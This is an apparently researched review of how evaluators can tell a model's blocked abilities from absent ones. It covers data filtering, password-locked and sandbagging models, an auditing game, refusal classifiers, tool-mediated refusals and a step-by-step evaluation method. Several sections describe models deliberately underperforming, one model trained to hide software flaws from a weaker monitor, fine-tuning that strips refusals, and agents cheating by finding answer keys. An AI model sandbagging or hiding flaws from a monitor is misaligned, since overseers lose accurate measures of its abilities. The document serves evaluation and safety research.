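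It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap to Mythos 5 comes from the training choice. The two models differ in other ways, and Mythos 5 might have been better at exploits even with the same training. UK AISI found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small company networks, and that version completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Those simulations contain known kinds of weakness, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so persistence and planning may matter more there than the specialized skill of writing a browser exploit.

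### Deep Ignorance: filtering from the start

Moonshot and Anthropic restricted only part of what their models learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, studied what happens when a model never reads the material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, they trained several language models from scratch, all with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design and the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in whether their text had been filtered for biology related to weapons.

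The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A looser version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept some of the harmless ones and reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

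O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall decline.

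The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters). The filtered models substantially resisted this training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering improved resistance by more than a factor of ten.

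Another experiment shows the difference between filtered and suppressed models more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on the unfiltered data and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when dangerous topics come up. They then trained both the filtered and the circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology test, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can't have taught much virology, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

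The filtered models lacked facts rather than the ability to use them. They did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up some of what it had never learned. The models were also small and far weaker than current commercial ones, and the researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions rather than laboratory work. A much stronger model might deduce more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data, as K3.1 Pro seems to have done with hacking.

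### The cost of restoring a skill

These experiments suggest that evaluators can tell a suppressed ability from an absent one by measuring how much further training the model needs before it shows the ability. If a little training is enough, the ability was suppressed, and if it takes about as much as teaching the ability from scratch, it was absent. Harding and Sharadin used a version of this reasoning in their argument about refusal training.

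To judge whether a restricted model needed only a little training to reach a certain score, evaluators can compare it with a model of similar general skill that never learned the subject. Suppose the second model needs 1,000 practice examples to reach that score. If the restricted model needs 20 (2% as many), it almost certainly had the skill already. If it needs 900 (90%), it was learning nearly from scratch. If it needs 400, it had some of the skill, or some closely related knowledge, and had to learn the rest.

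Many real cases will fall in that middle range because a skill like hacking has many parts. Opus 5 can find flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but finishes fewer exploits, so it might need little training on some parts and a lot on others. The ratio also depends on the chosen score, since a model might recover most of a skill quickly but need far longer for the last few points.

The comparison model matters as well, because a very capable model learns new subjects quickly, and someone who looked only at R could mistake fast learning for the return of a hidden ability. K3.1 Pro might need very little extra training to close its 9.5-point gap, even if the missing material was absent from its original training, because it already has most of the surrounding skill. Its ratio could then be high even though it needed little training. The ratio is the better guide to why a model failed, but the absolute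 amount of training matters more for judging the danger of published weights, since an attacker doesn't care whether the training revives an old skill or teaches a new one.

*Deep Ignorance* doesn't fully compare the training needed to restore the knowledge with the training needed to learn it the first time. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strict filter removed roughly 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times as much text as the researchers used to try to restore the knowledge. Much of the discarded text was harmless because they deliberately over-filtered, so the multiple for relevant text is smaller. The experiment shows that restoring the knowledge takes far more training than undoing a typical safeguard, but it doesn't establish that it takes as much as learning it the first time.

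O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think getting good training data would be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000.

A higher score after training also does not prove that knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on deliberately false biology, and the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models more attuned to biological language and so better at guessing. Evaluators can guard against this by checking the apparently restored skill with a different kind of test. They can also try the method on laboratory models with a deliberately hidden skill, whose correct diagnosis they already know.

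### A block and a gap in the same model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found both blocked and missing abilities in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI wanted to know the most harm a skilled, well-funded group could do with them. It trained internal copies further to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared their results with the release version's.

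| Test | Version for release | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0%, because it refused | Above the experts' 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below experts | Still below experts |
| Simulated network attacks, without hints | 0%, with no refusals | 0% |

The zeros in the first and last rows have different causes. The first was mostly due to a block, while the last reflected a real gap in ability, which Wallace and colleagues attribute mainly to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Even in the first row, the further training taught the model some biology while it removed the refusals, so not all of the increase can count as ability the model already had.

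OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that cut. This result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because OpenAI halved the data rather than trying to remove the subject entirely, and a model may learn most of what it needs from the remaining half. A developer's statement that it "filtered" the training data is therefore weak evidence of a missing ability unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how the model then scored.

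On average, the specially trained versions remained below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also under the threshold, and OpenAI released the weights. The study could have missed some ability because the researchers had limited data and fairly simple tools. They note that restoring the filtered documents might have helped.

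### Treating a real gap as a block

Someone who has learned to distrust scores of zero can overcorrect and assume that every model with a zero has a strong ability. For example, counting every refusal as a success would have given gpt-oss 100% on the long-form biology questions, five times the experts' score. A refusal shows that the answer was blocked, but the model might not have known the answer anyway.

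The same assumption can distort a forecast. The public version of Opus 5 has classifiers that block exploit development. With the safeguards off, Anthropic measured 131 full exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to the classifiers would expect stolen Opus 5 weights to match Mythos 5, and would overestimate the number of exploits by more than two-thirds. Further training by the thief could narrow the difference.

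Kimi K3 is a clearer case, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by the US and British governments. According to NIST, the US standards agency, on average K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An analyst who attributed K3's lower score to caution would have credited it with about 11 steps of hidden ability without evidence from the tests. A government might then restrict a model because of a danger it doesn't yet pose.

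Buyers can also mistake a missing ability for a blocked one. Anthropic offers approved security companies a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and a company might apply hoping for exploit development as good as Mythos 5's. Approval would remove some blocks, but the model would still lack the practice that Anthropic withheld during training. A company that needs better exploits should test the less restricted version on its own work before building a service around it.

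## Experiments on telling "will not" from "cannot"

An evaluator who decides that a commercial model can do a task it refused usually has no way to check. Researchers can instead build models whose abilities they already know and count how often a method gives the correct diagnosis.

### Models with a locked skill

A password-locked model does well only when its prompt contains a secret string, the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to copy a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so it serves as a target for methods that don't use the password. The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice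 questions.

Further training on correct examples worked best. When the task called for a long answer, training on a single example many times often recovered most of the locked skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn much less from a single-letter answer. On the code explanations, scores stayed well below the score with the password however many examples the researchers used.

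The examples also had to be good. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models' scores above Llama's own but often left them far below their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model had hidden abilities beyond those of the experts writing the examples.

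Unlocking one part of a skill usually unlocked the rest. For example, training on one category of mathematics problems restored the others, even when each category had its own password. Training on a subject that had not been locked did much less. A harmless practice set may therefore fail to bring out an ability that a model hides only on dangerous questions.

The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without supplying any. This recovered most of the skill at code and code explanations. It worked poorly on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward. If a model refused every attempt, there would presumably be nothing to reward.

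*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), also tested elicitation on models of this kind, and later researchers have varied the lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 underperforming models built from three open-weight ones. Some had a prompt telling them to answer badly. The others were locked by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or the addition of circuit breaking, which also changes the model's internal activity when the password is absent.

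Password locks may be too easy a test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, rate them as only partly resistant to prompting and not resistant to further training, and argue that breaking a weak lock is little evidence of how good the method is. They trained a model to withhold software flaws only when a weaker model checking its work would probably miss them. The model resisted prompting and, to some extent, further training, although its private reasoning still contained the right answer. The high recovery rates on password-locked models are therefore probably optimistic.

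### An audit with honest decoys

Recovering a hidden skill is easier than finding out which models have one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by researchers at UK AISI. In their contest, one team prepared five models, and the other had to identify which were deliberately underperforming.

Two of the models were sandbaggers, both made from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

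At first, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified only Oak correctly. They accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one they were confident should be deployed. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average.

Much of the testers' difficulty came from reading transcripts. Cedar's mistakes looked innocent because it had learned them from a model that really was weak. One of the honest models was a small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, and the testers found its errors suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An AI agent that analyzed transcripts flagged another honest model partly because its accuracy, 49.9%, was so close to 50%.

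Prompting also misled the testers. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including some expected to make no difference, such as Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and even apparently irrelevant prompts could raise an honest model's score. The testers never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on one correct example per test raised Cedar's scores sharply, and they identified it. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges and became less sure about Oak, so they finished with two correct answers out of five. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

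Hidden ability may explain only part of a model's improvement after training. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so a tester who treated the whole gain from training as hidden skill would have overestimated that skill almost threefold. An honest model also gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. On tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example.

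Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden skill. This is a problem for helpful-only versions, because a model that quietly gives poor answers could keep doing so after it stops refusing. Taylor and colleagues warn that such training could even cause hidden underperformance if it corrects only explicit refusals. They recommend that developers train the model on examples of the test itself instead.

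### How closely a lock resembles a refusal

A little further training can often undo a password lock or a trained refusal. A password lock is easier to study because researchers can use the password to show that the model has the skill, without any training that might have taught it.

A locked model gives a wrong answer that looks like a real attempt, while with an ordinary refusal the evaluator can usually tell that something stopped the model. The audit's poor detection rate is therefore more relevant to sandbagging, and to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 at launch, than to open refusals. After an open refusal, the evaluator still needs to find out how well the model would have done.

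Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a lock follows a simple rule, whereas ability hidden for other reasons may depend on context in complicated ways. In most of their experiments, they had also trained the strong version on the task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out. Locks they built into small models from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove.

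None of these experiments covers a classifier block, which further training of the model wouldn't remove.

### Reading the reason in a refusal

An evaluator who has only the text of a refusal often can't tell the reason from its wording. In the definitions that von Recum and colleagues gave their annotators, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the sample answer to requests for song lyrics, a dangerous virus and a sex scene. When that sentence is the whole response, annotators have to infer the reason from the request.

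Four people independently labeled 501 refusals, choosing from the study's 16 categories. At least three of them agreed on a category in about 70% of cases. Each person's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Von Recum and colleagues call this moderate and attribute it partly to unexplained refusals. They also deliberately chose unusual examples, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical sample.

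The best classifier the researchers trained matched the human majority 52.5% of the time, and the best language model they tried, Mistral Large, matched it 52.1% of the time. Guessing would have scored under 8%. The classifier cost about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't properly test OpenAI's o1 because it often refused to classify the refusals.

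These scores probably understate how well people and software can separate "cannot" from "should not". Many of the common confusions were between two "should not" categories, such as illegal requests and copyright, or two "cannot" categories, such as missing context and gaps in the training data. Merging the categories into two groups would remove those errors. Von Recum and colleagues don't report accuracy for the two groups, so it is unclear how much the scores would rise.

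Von Recum and colleagues also exclude the hardest cases, answers that fail to do the task without openly declining it. Every item in their data is a refusal, so a classifier trained on the data has no examples for learning to recognize an inadequate answer that was really a refusal.

Even a perfect label would give only the reason for the refusal, not whether the model could have done the task.

### What changes when the model has tools

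An evaluator can sometimes remove one of the possible reasons why a model didn't act. If a model says it can't send an email because it has no email tool, the evaluator can provide one and ask again. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on eight open-weight models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, using harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents.

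The models received each request in five versions. The first was an ordinary conversation without tools, and the second added a prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant. In the third and fourth, the model could see the relevant tools but had instructions to answer in prose, and one of these also included a standing instruction to use tools where possible. In the fifth, the model had instructions to carry out the request with the tools.

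Describing the model as an autonomous assistant made little consistent difference. Refusals fell in all eight models when tools were added, and fell further when the models were told to act. The table shows four of the models, with the middle column giving results for the version with the standing instruction to use tools.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
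|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The first three models look almost equally cautious in conversation but behave very differently when they can act. A model's refusal rate in a chat test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will stop when it works as an agent.

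Rodríguez and colleagues also sorted the conversational refusals by the reason the model gave. The next table shows each reason as a share of all replies. "Inability" means the model said it lacked the necessary tools or access.

| Model and type of request | Harm only | Inability only | Both | No reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harmful | 84.1% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, harmful | 68.9% | 4.2% | 25.6% | 0% |
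| Llama-3.1-70B, harmful | 15.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, harmless | 9.6% | 43.3% | 23.2% | 0.5% |

None of the models had tools in this condition, so none could have sent the emails or moved the money. Yet Qwen3-8B mentioned an inability in only about 13% of its replies to harmful requests. A refusal that mentions only harm is therefore no evidence that the model could have done the task. Conversely, a model that mentions an inability may still be able to do part of the task. When Gemma-4-31B was asked to write and promote a false story about a company, it said it had no tool for promoting the story but wrote it anyway.

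The study counts a reply that mentions only inability as a non-refusal. For Gemma-4-31B, counting those replies as refusals would raise its refusal rate on harmful requests from 94.5% to 98.7%. On harmless requests, it would more than double the rate, from 33.3% to 76.6%, and make the model look far more cautious than it was.

The labels have some weaknesses. A language model decided whether each conversational reply was a refusal, and a search for typical phrases identified the reason. When a second language model checked 40 replies from each of the eight tested models, the two agreed on 67.5% to 95% of them. That check covered only whether the reply was a refusal, so it doesn't show how accurate the reasons were. In the tests with tools, the researchers counted a model as complying if it called the right function. A model too weak to make the call could therefore look as though it had refused.

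In a separate experiment, the models worked over several turns and were scored on what they achieved. Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.6% of the harmful tasks, but when it used a harmful tool, it completed every part of the task only 5.9% of the time. Gemma-4-31B refused 57.6%, but when it used a harmful tool, it completed the whole task 59.4% of the time. If both models scored badly on the whole set, lack of skill would explain much of Llama's result, while refusals would explain much of Gemma's.

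### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal state before it writes anything. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether "I don't know" and "I shouldn't say" come from the same process. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had a question about something invented or unknowable, a request for something sensitive or harmful, and a near-identical version of each that the model could properly answer.

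The researchers tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions they had trained further to refuse in both situations. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal state on the answerable prompt from its state on the refused one and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the shift from answering to refusing.

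The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they matched best (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They diverged sharply only in the last few layers, where the knowledge direction favored words about what information is available and the safety direction favored words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

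Safety refusals are hard to isolate. A detector trained only on safety refusals also recognized knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. An evaluator who used such a detector to count policy refusals would probably include many cases where the model didn't know the answer. A detector trained on knowledge refusals did much worse on safety refusals, at 58% to 63%.

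The reason a model gives for refusing may also be unreliable. Son and colleagues gave models harmless prompts and pushed their internal states in one of the two directions. This generally made refusals more common, though the effect was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama. In one example they publish, pushing in one direction also shifted the model's explanation toward missing information, and pushing in the other shifted it toward safety, although the model's knowledge stayed the same.

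The study covers only part of what an evaluator means by "cannot". Its knowledge refusals concern missing or nonexistent information, so it does not cover a model that tries to write a program and fails. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases by keeping only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. They tested only single questions.

Taylor and colleagues' testers used a related method in the audit. They trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal state, to recognize deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and these scores were probably the best evidence available before training was allowed. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

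### What outsiders can do without the weights

A laboratory that can access a model only through its public API can still read refusals, change prompts and add tools. These methods can show that the model has an ability if some prompt reliably gets correct answers, but they can't rule an ability out, because a better prompt might exist.

Some APIs may also let the evaluator write the beginning of the model's answer. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that this partly recovers a locked skill without any examples or training. The method is easy to try where available, but a poor result would not show whether the skill is missing or blocked.

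Training on correct examples was the most effective method in these experiments. It requires permission to train the model but not to inspect its weights, so a developer's fine-tuning service could be enough. The developer would have to turn off any filters for the tested subject, since they could block the examples or the answers. The evaluator should also give the same training to a model known to be honest, to see how much of the improvement comes from the examples.

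Probes need access to the model's internal state. So does a method that adds random noise to the weights to disrupt underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Outsiders can use both on open-weight models, but for Fable 5 and other closed models, they would need the developer to run the tests or grant special access.

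## Designing an evaluation that separates a block from an inability

Most outside laboratories can't retrain a commercial model or look inside it, but they can avoid the most common mistakes by planning the test carefully and keeping good records. Some published guidance helps. METR wrote guidelines in 2024 on getting a model to perform at its full ability, and UK AISI has described how it checks transcripts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting benchmarks in January 2026. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on that draft.

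The July document does not cover tests of refusals, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. An evaluator can combine it with the other guidance into eight steps.

### Step 1: State what the score is meant to show

The evaluator should decide before the run whether to measure underlying ability or deployed performance, because a blocked task should be handled differently in each case. To measure deployed performance, the evaluator leaves the filters and fallback as a customer would have them and scores whatever comes back. When measuring underlying ability, the evaluator treats a blocked task as missing data. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

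An evaluator who chooses a rule after seeing the results could pick whichever one supports the expected conclusion. Evaluators also need to define a refusal early. In their methods, Weidener and colleagues count direct refusals and non-responsive answers, but their headline figure counts direct and indirect refusals. The two definitions give similar rates in their data (30.4% and 30.2%), but counting every kind of refusal together with partial answers gives 47.3%.

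Some evaluators will want to reword their prompts so that the model refuses less often. The International Network recommends tuning the prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score, and suggests setting aside 70% to 80% of the tasks for this. That would leave only 40 to 60 tasks of a 200-task test for the final score, so a small laboratory may do better to tune on similar tasks from another source.

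### Step 2: Record what happened in every attempt

PeerRank is a benchmark in which ten models answer questions and grade one another's answers. In a July 2026 run, its software reported that all 110 calls to Fable 5 had succeeded. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), an article from PeerRank's maker, Caura.ai, explains that some of the replies were empty refusals, which the API returns as successful responses. The software had thrown away the stop reason. When Caura.ai repeated the questions on another day, Fable 5 again refused four, all on basic biology, such as the difference between mitosis and meiosis. It answered the chemistry and physics questions included for comparison.

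The next run had 200 questions and a new column for blank answers, which listed six for Fable 5. The other models had graded these blanks around 1 out of 10, and PeerRank included those grades in the average. Fable 5 won a larger share of its head-to-head comparisons than any other model, but its average of 8.35 put it third, behind Opus 4.8 at 8.48.

If the six questions on which Fable 5 returned blanks are dropped for both models, Fable 5 averages about 8.58 and Opus 4.8 about 8.46, assuming Opus 4.8 scored its usual 9.24 for factual questions on those six. Fable 5 would therefore probably have come first without the blanks. According to the article, it would also come first if Opus 4.8 answered the six questions as a fallback. It probably would, but its score would then depend partly on Opus 4.8's answers, so dropping the questions for both models is a better correction. Caura.ai also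 needs the stop reason for each blank, because an empty reply can have causes other than a block. A DeepSeek model had three blanks in the same run.

For every call, the evaluator should save the name of the model that answered, the stop reason and its category, any fallback event and any denied tool call. The International Network adds the model version, the provider and all the test settings to this list. Records for whole tasks aren't detailed enough when several agents share a job, because a refusal moves only the agent that received it to the fallback model, as Bricken and colleagues note.

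UK AISI's Inspect harness does much of this automatically. It gives refusals the stop reason "content_filter" and shows the number of fallbacks for each task. It can also raise an error whenever a model refuses. By default, the first error stops the whole test, so the evaluator has to set Inspect to continue after errors.

Evaluators still need to check the automatic records. Inspect's fallback count for a task includes fallbacks during grading, so if the tested model also grades the answers, its refusal to grade one could look like a refusal to do the task. According to Inspect's documentation, the API doesn't report a refusal's category when a fallback model answers. But Anthropic's current documentation shows the category beside the handoff marker, so evaluators should look for it in the raw response.

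If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal instead, so a test that sends many requests at once may record more refusals than a slower one. After a fallback, Anthropic's system recognizes the conversation by its opening text. If the first of five attempts at the same task triggers a fallback, the other four might therefore go straight to the fallback model without reaching the tested model.

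### Step 3: Sort the outcomes

The log should let the evaluator put each attempt into one of seven groups.

| Outcome | What the record shows | How it counts toward underlying ability |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | A correct answer, with the tested model doing all the work | Success |
| Tried and failed | A real attempt with a wrong or unfinished result | Failure |
| Refused by the model | The model declines in its own words and doesn't give the answer | Blocked |
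| Blocked by a filter | A refusal stop reason, usually with a category and often with an empty reply | Blocked |
| Answered by another model | A fallback model in the usage record | Blocked, even if the answer is correct |
| Partial | Part of the task done and the rest missing | Depends on why the rest is missing |
| Technical fault | A crash, a broken tool or a grading error | Rerun |

METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, and a bug fix or a small amount of training would remove it. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Fixing a "tradeoff" failure for one kind of task may cause problems on others. Spurious failures include ethical refusals and false claims of inability, such as "I can't go online" from a model with internet access. For a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task,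 patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

Counting refusals as successes suits a developer who wants to avoid underestimating a danger. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate ability if evaluators mistake real failures for spurious ones, and can underestimate it if they make the opposite mistake. METR had not tested the categories experimentally, and describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

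METR puts refusals and software bugs in the same class, but a published table should list them separately. Rerunning a task after a crash will often produce a proper attempt, while a model that refused a request will usually refuse it again.

Filter blocks and the model's own refusals also need separate rows. Weidener and colleagues recorded blocks by a cloud provider's filter as direct safety refusals, without sending them to the models that judged the other answers. This is reasonable in a study of how often users get refusals, but a capability test loses useful information if it combines the two. A developer can switch off a filter for an approved evaluator but would need to provide a different version of the model to remove a trained refusal.

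Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It discusses API refusals and model refusals separately, and the test setup also helps to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' APIs, where either a filter or the model can stop a request. It runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, so any refusal must come from the model.

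This setup imitates what a determined user could do with each model, since anyone running open weights can leave the filters out. But a closed model gets credit for its developer's filter as well as its own training. To compare training alone, readers would need the closed models' results with the filters off. Removing the API refusals from the count would not be enough, because nobody would know whether the model itself would have refused those requests.

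### Step 4: Read the transcripts

Some refusals look like wrong answers in the log. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking challenges. One model, which UK AISI calls B4, often refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which an automatic grader would have recorded as a wrong answer. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve those tasks.

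Another model, B5, triggered a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. It still solved 55% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, matching the best model from the other developer. A score that gives credit for one success in ten attempts can therefore hide many blocks.

Reading transcripts also helps evaluators classify attempts in which the model gave up. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that several agents often abandoned difficult tasks, and that in about 30% of their messages they said the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. UK AISI's full study calls this an "eventual soft refusal", but a model that gives up after a serious attempt may have reached the limit of its ability. Unless the transcript shows that the model stopped for a policy reason, the evaluator should count the attempt as tried and failed, and perhaps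 rerun the task with a prompt that encourages the model to continue.

Keyword searches miss many refusals. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched transcripts from hacking tests for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but manual reading turned up clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. They then had a language model label each transcript with one of four categories:

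- no refusal
- a partial refusal, in which the agent resists but makes meaningful progress
- an indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so
- a critical refusal, in which it never attempts the task

People should check a sample of these labels, including some on transcripts the language model didn't flag, to estimate how many refusals it missed.

Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis. An evaluator who is counting blocks should classify the outcomes before removing any runs, because a blocked run may be empty or may have ended in an error. Deleting blocked runs would shrink the test and raise the score.

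METR recommends reading every run that fell short of the best possible score and writing down why it failed. This is practical for a test of 200 tasks. For a larger test, the evaluator can read a large enough random sample. If 20 randomly chosen apparent failures from a large test contain no hidden refusals, such refusals could still make up as much as about 14% of all its apparent failures. With a sample of 60, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

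Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of a few successful runs, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, describes using transcript tools to find cases in which models had cheated.

### Step 5: Test the same skill on harmless tasks

If a model refuses a task, a harmless version of the task may show whether the model has the necessary skill. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, one at each of three risk levels, that differ mainly in their biological target. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. The researchers checked that prompt lengths didn't differ significantly between the risk levels and that no technical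 term appeared at only one level.

They used these sets to study refusals, but an evaluator could also grade the answers. If a model designs a good binder for the human receptor but refuses the toxin request, a general lack of design skill probably doesn't explain the missing answer.

In the PeerRank case, Fable 5 correctly answered a comparison question about the chemical formula for water. This helped show that its refusals depended on the subject of the question, but gave no evidence about whether the model understood cell division.

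The evaluator should also write harmless versions of some tasks that the model did attempt. If the model usually solves both versions of a task or fails both, the harmless versions are probably a good guide to the originals. If it solves many more of the harmless ones, they are too easy.

### Step 6: Repeat the test in another harness and on another date

A different harness can change both how often a model refuses and how well it performs, and developers adjust their filters over time. The evaluator should change the harness and the test date separately to tell which one caused a difference in results.

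Tasks blocked in one run and attempted in the other give direct evidence about ability on the kind of work the safeguards stop. Before relying on this evidence, the evaluator should compare the two runs on the tasks blocked in neither, to check that the model itself hasn't changed. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of compression or a faulty configuration.

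### Step 7: Ask for a version without the safeguards

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version of the model and a version without the safeguards that run during use. With only the filters off, the evaluator can see how the ordinary model would have responded to the requests the filters blocked.

The evaluator should run the helpful-only version on every task, including those the ordinary model attempted, to check whether the extra training has changed its ability. METR also suggests trying the evaluation procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the evaluator already knows.

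### Step 8: Publish the separate counts and the range

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure the underlying ability of Model X, an invented model, to repair insecure software. It gives the model one attempt at each of 200 tasks, with the safeguards and fallback on. The harness records 92 correct answers, or 46%.

The first column of the table shows how the attempts are classified in the log. The laboratory then reruns the six tasks that had technical faults, and Model X solves three, fails two and is blocked by a filter on the last. Of the ten partial answers, six left out a step for safety reasons and four were failed attempts at a full answer. The staff also read all 44 apparent failures and find that four were refusals submitted as answers, which also happened in the UK AISI study.

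| Outcome | From the log | After reruns and reading |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Model X alone | 80 | 83 |
| Tried and failed | 44 | 46 |
| Refused by Model X | 16 | 26 |
| Blocked by a filter, no fallback answer | 14 | 15 |
| Answered by another model | 30 | 30 |
| Partial | 10 | 0 |
| Technical fault | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Model X solved 83 of the 200 tasks alone, and the fallback model solved 12 of its 30, so a user would receive 95 correct answers. Blocks stopped Model X on another 71 tasks (26 + 15 + 30). Without the blocks, it might have solved none of these, all of them, or any number in between, so its underlying ability is between 83 and 154 tasks.

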